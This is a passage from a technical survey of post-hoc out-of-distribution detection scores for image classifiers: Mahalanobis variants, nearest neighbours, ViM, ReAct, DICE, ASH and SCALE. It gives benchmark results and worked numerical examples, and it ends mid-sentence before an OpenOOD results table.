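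Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on the five OOD sets of OpenOOD. These are the mean FPR95 values:

| Score | Mean FPR95 over 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0 |
| MSP | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 |
| ViM | 41.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 34.9 |

Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, and two augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths were already close to what would be expected under a Gaussian. A few networks improved much more than the average. On another ResNet-50, trained contrastively, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, which accounts for 1.2 points of the 7.6-point average gain.

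*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) later found a smaller benefit from normalising. On the same five OOD sets, with 12 vision transformers, it lowered the mean FPR95 from 37.2% to 36.0%. The sample leaves out the Swin and ConvNeXt families, where Müller and Hein saw some of the largest gains, and includes two ViTs on which normalising raised FPR95 by about three points. Normalising still helped on average, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which networks are tested.

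Janiak and colleagues also varied the degree of normalisation by dividing h by ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 normalises them fully. At β = 0.5, vectors of lengths 16 and 4 become vectors of lengths 4 and 2. The best β varied widely across networks and OOD sets, and it was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length.

To choose β without OOD images, they estimate two properties of the ID features: the number of directions in which the features vary locally, and how steeply the variances within a class fall off from the largest to the smallest. They multiply the two and pick the β at which this product, plotted against β, has its clearest turning point. The procedure brought the mean FPR95 down to 35.3%, only 0.7 points better than full normalisation despite the extra steps.

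### The relative version for near-OOD images

Mahalanobis has a different problem with near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and split the distance into the contribution from each direction. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, the distances were similar for both groups. The total distance still includes those directions, and their random variation hides the difference found along the first 120.

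Ren and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation of 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the two ID classes have means of −1 and +1, and the OOD points have means of −3 and +3. All the other features have mean zero for both ID and OOD points. An OOD point is typically 2 units from the nearest class mean, which adds 2²/0.25² = 64 to its distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. A difference of 64 is modest relative to that noise, and a normal approximation predicts an AUROC of about 83%. They measured 83.13%, even though the first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly.

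Their fix is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, and to subtract the distance d₀ from this background. The relative Mahalanobis score is

−min_c (d_c − d₀).

For a feature unrelated to class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are almost the same, so their contributions cancel. In the simulation, this leaves only the first feature. The relative distance is then about 0 for an ID point and about 56 for an OOD point, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

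On the real CIFAR-100 task, AUROC rose from 74.91% to 81.01%, compared with 80.14% for MSP. On a task with DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, it rose from 53.10% to 68.98%. The background distance helps because it contains the same noise as the class distances, though it is nearly useless by itself, with an AUROC of 52.88% on the CIFAR task.

The relative version's benefit mostly disappears when a network is pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the ID classes. On a fine-tuned ViT, plain Mahalanobis reached 94.42% on the CIFAR-100 task and the relative version 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most features unrelated to the classes. Janiak and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. Both versions averaged 37.2% FPR95 across their 12 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas the relative version helped most on models without fine-tuning.

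Normalisation seems to make the background term unnecessary too. On the near-OOD set NINCO, relative Mahalanobis averaged 49.2% FPR95 over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, against 53.8% for plain Mahalanobis. After normalisation, the relative version averaged 43.2% and the plain version 42.9%. Janiak and colleagues got their best results for one ViT mainly from low-variance directions, so the CIFAR analysis does not show that these directions are always noise.

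### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian altogether. A statistical test rejected normality for the features of every class they examined, although with thousands of images per class such a test will also reject small and harmless deviations. Their detector keeps a list of training features and has no model to fit:

1. Normalise the features of every training image to length 1 and store them.
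2. Normalise the features of the new image in the same way.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest, r_k. The score is −r_k.

For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 gives √1 = 1.0. Suppose k is 3 and a photograph of a cat has cosines of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.9 with its three nearest stored vectors. The third cosine determines the score, which is −0.45. If the third-highest cosine for a photograph of a teapot is 0.5, its score is −1.0, so it looks more like an outlier. Using the third neighbour rather than the nearest one prevents a single stray training image from making the teapot look in-distribution.

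Normalising matters even more for nearest neighbours than for Mahalanobis. Without it, long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Two vectors of length 20 with a cosine of 0.9 are 8.9 units apart, while vectors of lengths 4 and 5 with a cosine of 0.5 are only 4.6 units apart. In the network that Sun and colleagues examined, ID images had longer vectors, so without normalisation they often looked more isolated than the outliers. Skipping normalisation raised FPR95 by 61.05 points. Müller and Hein note that ID features are not always longer in other networks, but dividing by the length removes the problem either way.

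The distance r_k also gives an estimate of density. If k of the n training vectors lie within r_k of the new image, the density around it is roughly k/n divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. A smaller r_k means a smaller volume and a higher density, so −r_k ranks images by estimated density without assuming any shape for the distribution. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the best possible decision rule under this estimate, provided that OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is low. Near-OOD images don't meet that condition, because their features cluster near the classes they resemble.

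### The choice of k and the cost

Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to choose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th.

The detector has to search the whole training set for each image, but a fast search library makes this quick. Processing an ImageNet picture took 10.31 milliseconds, including running the network itself, compared with 7.04 for MSP and 35.83 for Mahalanobis. Storage is a bigger burden than time, since 2,048 features for each of about 1.28 million training images take up roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

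The nearest-neighbour score needs only a random 1% of the training images. With that sample and k lowered to 10, Sun and colleagues got a mean FPR95 of 54.32% on ImageNet, against 54.68% with the full set. The extra computing time became too small to measure.

### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The table gives FPR95, with energy on the ordinary network for comparison.

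| OOD set | Energy, ordinary network | Nearest neighbours, ordinary network | Nearest neighbours, contrastive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 59.77 | 30.18 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 68.88 | 48.99 |
| Places | 64.92 | 78.15 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 10.90 | 15.55 |
| Mean | 58.41 | 54.68 | 38.47 |

On the ordinary network, nearest neighbours have a better average than energy only because of Textures. Over the other three sets, energy has the better mean, at 60.0% against 68.9% for nearest neighbours. Energy also has the higher AUROC even with Textures included, at 86.17% against 84.37%. Someone expecting unfamiliar plants or landscapes would have chosen energy.

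With contrastive features, the mean FPR95 drops to 38.47% and the mean AUROC rises to 90.91%. Sun and colleagues present this as an 18.01-point improvement in FPR95 over the best baseline, ODIN, at 56.48%. But ODIN ran on the ordinary network, so the comparison mixes the effect of the score with the effect of retraining. A version of Mahalanobis on the same contrastive network had an FPR95 of 63.24%. That comparison is fairer, and it also favours nearest neighbours over a Gaussian.

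Müller and Hein's results include energy on a ResNet-50 that also had supervised contrastive training. On the OpenOOD sets, mean FPR95 was 47.0% for nearest neighbours, 47.3% for energy and 44.5% for Mahalanobis with normalised features. Contrastive training therefore seems to help energy about as much as it helps nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian can do well on such features. Sun and colleagues used different OOD sets, so these figures don't refute theirs, but they make it hard to credit the improvement to the score itself.

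### ViM

Wang and colleagues started from the observation that some outliers are easy to spot in the features and hard to spot in the logits, while for others it is the other way round. Their score, ViM (virtual-logit matching), invents one additional class for outliers. The logit of this class comes from the part of the features that the training data hardly uses. The detector requires training images but no labels, and the calculation has five steps:

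1. Move the origin. Subtract from the features the point o at which all the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible if there are more classes than features. With h′ = h − o, the constants in the last layer drop out and each logit is simply zₖ = wₖ · h′.
2. Find the principal subspace. Compute h′ for many training images, stack the results as the rows of a matrix X, and take the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. These span the directions in which the training features mostly lie. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 images and set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones.
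3. Take the residual. Remove from h′ its projection onto the principal subspace. The length of what is left, r, measures how far the image strays from the usual directions.
4. Scale it. Multiply r by a constant α to get a virtual logit, αr. The constant is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual. If these averages are 12 and 8, α is 1.5.
5. Apply the softmax to the K real logits and the virtual one together. The probability of the virtual class is the score.

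The scaling is needed because the softmax is sensitive to the size of its inputs. A raw residual of 3 next to a top logit of 12 would get a probability of about one in 8,000, and doubling the residual would raise that to only about one in 400. After scaling, the virtual logit is on average as large as the top real one.

Written out, the score is

V = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)).

A higher V means a more OOD-like image, the reverse of the convention used for the other scores. Dividing V by 1 − V cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp(αr) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Taking the logarithm then gives

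log(V / (1 − V)) = αr − log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

This quantity rises whenever V rises, so it ranks images in the same order as V. Its second term is the energy E(x) at T = 1, so ViM is energy plus a multiple of the residual.

With α = 1.5, an image with logits of 6 and 2 and a residual of 3 has a virtual logit of 4.5. Since log(e⁶ + e²) is 6.02, the difference is −1.52 and V is 0.18. Another image with the same logits but a residual of 5 has a virtual logit of 7.5, so the difference is +1.48 and V is 0.81. Energy and MSP would each give the two images the same score.

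### What the logits miss and what the residual misses

Wang and colleagues compared ViM with eight other scores on BiT, using ImageNet as the ID data. Their four OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures (without four categories that overlap with ImageNet), their own OpenImage-O, and ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 images selected because they fool OOD detectors. The table shows AUROC for most of the scores. KL matching compares an image's softmax probabilities with the average probabilities for each class, and "residual" is r on its own.

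| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 | 77.25 |
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| KL matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| ReAct | 88.94 | 90.64 | 91.45 | 67.07 | 84.53 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
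| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

Scores based on logits detect textures poorly. A close-up of a surface can contain enough of a known object's pattern to produce a high logit, while the rest of its features point in directions that are rare in photographs of objects. On this network, the average residual is 8.16 for Textures, compared with 4.65 for iNaturalist. Energy reaches only 81.09% on Textures, while the residual reaches 97.66%. Even the angle between the feature vector and the directions that can affect the logits gives 95.50% alone. This fits Sun and colleagues' results, where nearest neighbours beat energy on an ordinary network only on Textures.

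The residual fails on iNaturalist for the opposite reason. An unfamiliar plant has leaves, petals and a natural background, like many ImageNet pictures, so its features stay close to the principal subspace. The plant is detectable because it doesn't match any particular class well, but the residual contains no information about classes. It scores 76.76%, well below the 87.92% of plain MSP.

Mahalanobis behaves much like the residual on Textures and ImageNet-O, which makes sense because it also gives the most weight to directions with little variance. It does better on iNaturalist, where the class means are useful.

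ViM beats both of the scores it combines on all four sets. Its mean AUROC of 90.91% is 4.29 points above that of Mahalanobis, the best of the other scores, and its mean FPR95 is 41.46%, against 53.34%. ViM still has the highest mean AUROC, at 93.3%, when ImageNet-O, on which scores based on logits do very poorly, is left out, but its lead shrinks to 2.9 points and the runner-up is ReAct. On iNaturalist, ViM comes third, behind KL matching and ReAct. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small residuals there, which limit how much the virtual logit can help.

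On a vision transformer, ViM's mean lead over Mahalanobis was only 0.21 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM cannot make up for poor features, because it does not change the network. ViM does not appear to be sensitive to its settings. Performance changed little over a wide range of D, and multiplying α by various factors brought no overall improvement, although a different α could improve detection of one kind of outlier while worsening detection of another. ViM adds about as much computation as the network's last layer.

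## Clipping activations and pruning weights: ReAct and DICE

ReAct and DICE keep the energy formula and change the logits that go into it, whereas ViM adds a term to the energy and leaves the features and the last layer unchanged. ReAct caps the value of each feature, and DICE removes some of the weights that connect the features to the logits.

### How a few high activations inflate the energy score

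*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) plots the average value of each of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ID images, the averages are nearly the same across features. For the plant pictures from iNaturalist, they vary widely, and a few features have averages far above the rest. SUN, Places and Textures show the same pattern.

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so one very large feature raises the logit of every class with a positive weight on it. It also lowers the logits of classes with a negative weight on it, but energy depends mostly on the highest logits, so this does little to offset the increase. An OOD image with a few extreme features can therefore be scored as more in-distribution than an ID image.

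ReAct, short for rectified activations, replaces each feature z with min(z, c), recomputes the logits and takes their energy. The threshold c is a percentile of the activations on ID images. Setting it at the 90th percentile leaves nine out of ten ID activations unchanged. In this ResNet-50, the 90th percentile is c = 1.00.

Take a classifier with a single class, three features, all weights equal to 1 and no constant. The negative energy is then just the sum of the features:

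| Image | Features | Sum | Features clipped at 1.0 | Sum after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 0.5, 0.8, 6.0 | 7.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.3 |
| ID | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 2.7 |

Before clipping, the OOD image scores much higher than the ID image. Clipping lowers the OOD image's score by 5.0 and the ID image's by only 0.1, so the ID image then scores higher.

On the real network, clipping cut the FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.72% to 20.38%. Mean FPR95 over Huang and Li's four OOD sets fell from 58.41% to 31.43%, and mean AUROC rose from 86.17% to 92.95%. Clipping also lowered mean FPR95 when Sun, Guo and Li replaced energy with other scores, but by less. It fell from 66.95% to 58.28% with MSP and from 56.48% to 44.10% with ODIN.

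They called the energy result state of the art in 2021. Sun (2023) repeats the same figures in a doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, but calls the result competitive.

### How much to clip

The choice of percentile matters a great deal. These are the results for the ResNet-50, averaged over the four OOD sets. The last column is the accuracy on ID images if the classifier also picks the class from the clipped features, which is optional.

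| Percentile | Threshold c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Clipping at the 99th percentile, which affects only 1% of ID activations, gives about half of the total improvement in FPR95. This supports the idea that a few extreme values cause most of the harm to detection. Clipping too much hurts detection more than clipping too little. At the 65th percentile, FPR95 is 16 points higher than with no clipping.

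In the toy example, the threshold c can be too high or too low. With c = 2.25, the OOD image still scores higher than the ID image, 3.55 to 2.8. With c = 0.5, all six features become 0.5 and both images score 1.5, so the detector can't tell them apart. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 scores the ID image higher. For the real network, Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile that sets c using images of pure noise.

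Clipping works only near the end of the network. Clipping the output of an earlier block of layers gave a mean FPR95 between 63.87% and 84.83%, worse than plain energy in every case. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which ID and OOD images share.

### The rectified-Gaussian analysis

Sun, Guo and Li also tried to explain mathematically why clipping affects OOD images more. They model an ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, which means drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and setting it to zero if it is negative. Clipping at c then lowers the average activation by

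σφ(u) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(u)), where u = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

For OOD images, they assume that each feature has its own typical level and that these levels are positively skewed, so most are ordinary and a few are much higher. Averaged over features, the activations then have a long right tail. The model represents this by stretching the upper half of the normal curve by a factor s greater than 1, which changes the reduction to

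s²σφ(u/s) − s(c − μ)(1 − Φ(u/s)).

With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, clipping lowers the average ID activation by 0.042. Stretching the upper half by s = 1.4 raises the reduction to 0.137, and doubling σ to 1 without skew raises it to 0.198. Clipping therefore removes more from OOD activations if they are more skewed or more variable than ID activations. Sun, Guo and Li measured the skew but did not derive it from anything more basic.

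The argument weakens when it moves from features to logits. To conclude that OOD logits fall more than ID logits, ReAct assumes that the weights of every class have a positive sum. The paper says this loses no generality, because adding a positive constant to all the weights leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. But adding the constant shifts all of an input's logits equally, which changes the energy.

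The assumption is also unlikely to hold in an ordinary network. As the discussion of energy showed, plain gradient descent with weight decay shrinks the average weight vector over the classes towards zero. The sums of each class's weights then average about zero, so they can't all be positive. Sun, Guo and Li acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their main experiments did not impose it. The analysis explains why clipping removes more activation from OOD images, but their energy scores probably fall more because of the highest logits, which extreme features inflate most.

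Clipping can also follow from different assumptions. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for the function of a single feature that best separates ID from OOD values, with a penalty for keeping information that does not help. They assumed Gaussian ID features and tried three distributions for the OOD features, including a Gaussian, which has no skew. With a strong penalty, the best function levelled off at high values in all three cases, much as ReAct does. With a weak penalty, it tended to slope downwards at high values. For the two OOD distributions with heavier tails, the best function also set small values to zero, which ReAct does not do.

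### Where the high activations come from

Sun, Guo and Li offer batch normalisation as "one plausible explanation" for the extreme values. Many networks use this step to keep activations in a stable range. After training, it takes each unit's activation, subtracts the unit's average over the training images and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If a unit has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on ID images, an OOD image that gives it a value of 0.8 produces a normalised value of 6, far outside the usual range.

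To test this, they ran the OOD images through the network using averages and standard deviations recomputed from a batch of OOD images. The extreme values disappeared, and AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct and 89.95% for plain energy. This method cannot serve as a detector, because it requires knowing in advance which images are OOD. The AUROC is also hard to interpret, because the ID and OOD images went through differently adjusted networks, and that difference alone could help separate them.

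Batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in networks without it. Sun, Guo and Li examined one network with group normalisation, which uses statistics from each image separately, and one with weight normalisation, which rescales the weights. Neither relies on stored averages from the training images, yet in both, OOD images produced more erratic activations than ID images. Clipping lowered mean FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% in the first network and from 50.34% to 26.80% in the second. With group normalisation, however, AUROC on Textures fell slightly, from 83.22% to 81.76%. Their more general explanation is that training adapts any network to ID data, whatever its normalisation. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the deviations are so often upwards.

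### What ReAct needs from the network

ReAct clips every feature at the same threshold, so it works only in networks where ID activations stay at similar, moderate levels across features and OOD images push some features well above those levels. If ID images also produce strong peaks that help identify the class, clipping removes useful evidence. Clipping also doesn't help when OOD images differ from ID images without producing high activations.

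Not every trained network meets these conditions. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50s with different training recipes and found that ReAct performed markedly worse at the higher accuracies. Its benefit also depends on the architecture. Outside image recognition, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied clipping at the 90th percentile to networks that classify brain signals from imagined movements. Only one detector on one dataset improved significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

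### DICE

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, trace part of the problem to the last layer's weights. A class usually depends on a limited number of features, but its logit adds up all of them. On an OOD image, many features that hardly matter for the class can become active, and together they add noise to the logit. DICE, short for directed sparsification, removes the less useful connections:

1. Average each feature over the ID training images.
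2. For every class k and feature i, multiply the weight by that average. The result, vₖᵢ = wₖᵢ · mean(hᵢ), is the average contribution of the feature to the class.
3. Keep the weights with the largest contributions in the whole last layer and set the others to zero.
4. For a new image, compute the logits with the remaining weights and take their energy.

The first three steps happen once, before the detector is used. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and Li drop 70% of the roughly two million weights.

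Here is a small classifier with two classes and three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on ID images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight for cat | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Weight for dog | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to cat | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to dog | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose DICE keeps only two of the six weights, the one from feature 1 to cat and the one from feature 2 to dog. An ID photograph of a cat with features (1.5, 0.2, 0.1) has cat and dog logits of 2.9 and −1.0 before pruning, and 3.0 and 0.4 after. An OOD image with features (0.5, 0.5, 3.0) has logits of 3.5 and 3.5 before pruning, and 1.0 and 1.0 after. The OOD image's negative energy falls from 4.19 to 1.69, while the cat's rises from 2.92 to 3.07. The ID image now scores higher, as it should, because pruning removed the contribution of feature 3, which supplied most of the OOD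 image's score and is nearly inactive on ID images.

DICE first removes the weights with the most negative contributions. ResNet features are never negative, so only negative weights can make negative contributions. Ordinary pruning removes the weights smallest in magnitude, regardless of sign, and so keeps large negative ones. On ImageNet, with 70% of the weights removed, ordinary pruning had a mean FPR95 of 52.81%, compared with 34.75% for DICE. Removing weights at random gave 76.28%, which is worse than not pruning at all.

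### The variance argument

Sun and Li explain the improvement by the variance of the logits. If the contributions to a logit are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dropping t of them lowers the variance by exactly

σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₜ²,

where σᵢ² is the variance of contribution i on OOD images. Less variance means that fewer OOD images reach a high logit by accident. On a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers from SVHN, most pairs of contributions were in fact close to uncorrelated.

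This reasoning is correct but incomplete. Under the same assumption, removing any set of contributions lowers the variance, yet random pruning makes detection worse. The detector must also preserve the difference between ID and OOD images. Sun and Li measured this difference on CIFAR-100 as the gap between the two groups' average maximum logits, which was 6.67 without pruning and between 7.28 and 8.04 when they removed 10% to 90% of the weights. DICE therefore appears to work because it removes noise while keeping the connections that identify known classes.

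DICE is also less sensitive to its setting than ReAct. On ImageNet, mean FPR95 stays between 34.58% and 34.75% when 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights are dropped. Dropping only 10% lowers it from 58.41% to 40.25%, so most of the benefit comes from removing the most negative contributions. Detection becomes worse than plain energy only at the extreme, where dropping 99% of the weights raises FPR95 to 75.79%.

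### Combining the two

ReAct limits extreme activations in each image, regardless of their weights. DICE uses ID data to choose which connections to keep, and keeps the same ones for every image. Each method can leave errors that the other reduces. In the small classifier above, a value of 6 in feature 1 would still add 12 to the cat logit after DICE, because that connection is one of the two it keeps. Clipping the feature at 1 would reduce this to 2. ReAct doesn't change unimportant features that stay below the threshold, even when many of them are moderately active.

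Sun and Li therefore applied both, clipping the features and then computing the logits with the remaining weights. The table gives FPR95 on the ImageNet ResNet-50:

| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | DICE | DICE with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 25.63 | 18.64 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 35.15 | 25.45 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 46.49 | 36.86 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 31.72 | 28.07 |
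| Mean | 58.41 | 31.43 | 34.75 | 27.25 |

The combination has the lowest mean, 4.18 points below ReAct alone. Sun and Li report a difference of 5.78 points in their text, which does not match their table. The gain comes from Textures. Over the other three sets, ReAct alone averages 26.1% and the combination 27.0%, so adding DICE makes detection slightly worse there. Mean AUROC over all four sets rises only from 92.95% to 93.40%.

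DICE alone is worse than ReAct on ImageNet, but Sun and Li found the opposite with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where mean FPR95 was 49.72% for DICE, 62.27% for ReAct and 68.45% for energy. The reduction of "up to 12.55%" relative to ReAct in their introduction comes from this test. With the same architecture on CIFAR-10, DICE reached 20.83%, while ReAct (26.45%) was almost identical to energy (26.55%).

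## Pruning and rescaling activations: ASH and SCALE

ASH, short for activation shaping, removes an image's smallest activations, often 90% of the total, whereas ReAct limits the largest. Two of ASH's three versions also change the values of the remaining activations. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH as a detector that needs no training images, because the pruning threshold comes from the image itself.

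### The three versions of ASH

All three versions begin in the same way, with the features of one image and a pruning percentage p:

1. Find t, the p-th percentile of this image's own features.
2. Add up all the features to get s₁.
3. Set every feature below t to zero. Call the number of remaining features n and their sum s₂.

ASH-P leaves the features that remain after pruning unchanged. ASH-B sets each of them to s₁/n, and ASH-S multiplies each by exp(s₁/s₂). The detector then computes the logits from the resulting features and calculates their energy.

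Here are two images with five features each, of which ASH keeps the top two:

| | Peaked image | Even image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 |
| s₁ | 10 | 10 |
| s₂ | 7 | 4.3 |
| ASH-P | 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2, 2.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Factor exp(s₁/s₂) | 4.2 | 10.2 |
| ASH-S | 16.7, 12.5, 0, 0, 0 | 22.5, 21.5, 0, 0, 0 |

ASH-S boosts the image with evenly spread features much more than the one dominated by a few large features. The scaling factor depends only on how the total is spread over the features, since doubling every feature doubles the sums before and after pruning and leaves their ratio unchanged.

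This fits ReAct's account of OOD images, in which a few features are much larger than the rest. Those features supply most of the total, so s₁/s₂ is close to 1 and the factor is small. An ID image with more even features gets a larger factor. ASH-S keeps the extreme values that ReAct would clip and multiplies all the OOD image's remaining features by the smaller factor.

The toy example used for ReAct shows what each step contributes. The classifier has one class and all its weights are 1, so the score is the sum of the features. The OOD image has features (0.5, 0.8, 6.0), the ID image has (0.9, 1.1, 0.8), and only the largest feature counts as a survivor.

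| | OOD image | ID image |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Pruning only | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Factor | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Pruning and rescaling | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Rescaling only | 24.6 | 35.7 |

Only rescaling without pruning puts the ID image first. Pruning removes a larger share of the ID image's total, which counteracts the larger factor. But the equal weights hide a possible benefit of pruning. In a real classifier, small activations can add noise to the logits, a problem DICE addresses by removing weights.

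### Which step does the work

Djurisic and colleagues tested many variants on the ImageNet ResNet-50 with Huang and Li's four OOD sets. These are the mean results:

| Variant | Features pruned | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| ASH-P | 60% | 50.32 | 89.04 |
| ASH-S | 70% | 31.64 | 93.33 |
| ASH-S | 90% | 22.80 | 95.12 |
| ASH-S with the factor s₁/s₂ | 90% | 36.72 | 92.31 |
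| ASH-B | 90% | 27.58 | 94.24 |
| ASH-B | 65% | 22.73 | 95.06 |

Pruning alone (ASH-P) accounts for 8 of the 36 points by which ASH-S improves on energy. The comparison is inexact because ASH-P prunes 60% of the features and the best ASH-S prunes 90%. But ASH-S reaches 31.64% when it prunes only 70%, so most of the improvement must come from rescaling.

The exponential also matters, since using s₁/s₂ itself as the scaling factor raises FPR95 from 22.80% to 36.72%. In the first toy table, s₁/s₂ is 1.4 for the peaked image and 2.3 for the even one, so the even image's factor is 1.6 times as large as the peaked image's without the exponential and 2.5 times as large with it.

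ASH-B does as well as ASH-S without an exponential, apparently for a different reason. At 90% pruning, ASH-B and the plain-ratio version keep the same features and make them sum to s₁. The only difference is that ASH-B sets these features to the same value, which lowers FPR95 from 36.72% to 27.58%. Equalising removes extreme values, much as ReAct does.

Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the values of the surviving features with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features pruned, FPR95 was 45.37%, well below energy's, so which features survive is informative even without their values. With 90% pruned, FPR95 was 59.35%, slightly worse than energy's, although they write that this variant consistently beats energy.

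The threshold has to be set separately for each image. With a single threshold taken from the training data, the FPR95 of ASH-S at 90% rose to 54.74%. This is likely because a fixed threshold makes the scaling factor depend on the strength of the activations as well as their shape. An image with weak activations has few features above the threshold, so s₂ is small and the factor is large, even if the image is unlike anything in the training set.

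Combining ASH with ReAct did not help. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 24.88% for the combination and 22.80% for ASH-S alone, and the combination's FPR95 was also slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This makes sense if the two methods respond to the same extreme values, because clipping those values first makes an image's peaked activations more even.

### SCALE

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that rescaling was responsible for ASH's success and that pruning was holding it back. Their detector, SCALE, computes the same ratio as ASH-S, r = s₁/s₂, but applies the factor to every feature:

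h′ = exp(r) · h.

It then computes the logits from h′ and takes their energy. Pruning is now only a step in calculating r.

Apart from the constants in the last layer, multiplying all the features by exp(r) multiplies all the logits by exp(r). The factor is at least e, or about 2.7, and often much larger. Logits of 12 and 10 with a factor of 10 become 120 and 100, and the negative energy is then 120 to many decimal places. The score is therefore very nearly

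exp(r) · z_max,

and, when the largest logit is positive, its logarithm is r + log z_max. SCALE adds a measure of how evenly the features are spread to a measure of how strongly they point to a known class. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, gives a similar account, describing the scaling methods as a fusion of two complementary signals, each of which can compensate when the other fails.

SCALE also avoids the small loss of accuracy that ASH causes when the classifier predicts from the pruned features. On ImageNet, pruning 90% of the features lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 74.98%. Xu and colleagues argue that scaling all the features equally keeps the classes in the same order. This is exact only if the last layer's biases are zero, since they are not scaled, but they report an unchanged accuracy of 76.18%. The advantage is modest in practice because a system using ASH can still predict the class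 from the original features.

On the OpenOOD test with a ResNet-50, where both methods use p = 85%, the results were as follows:

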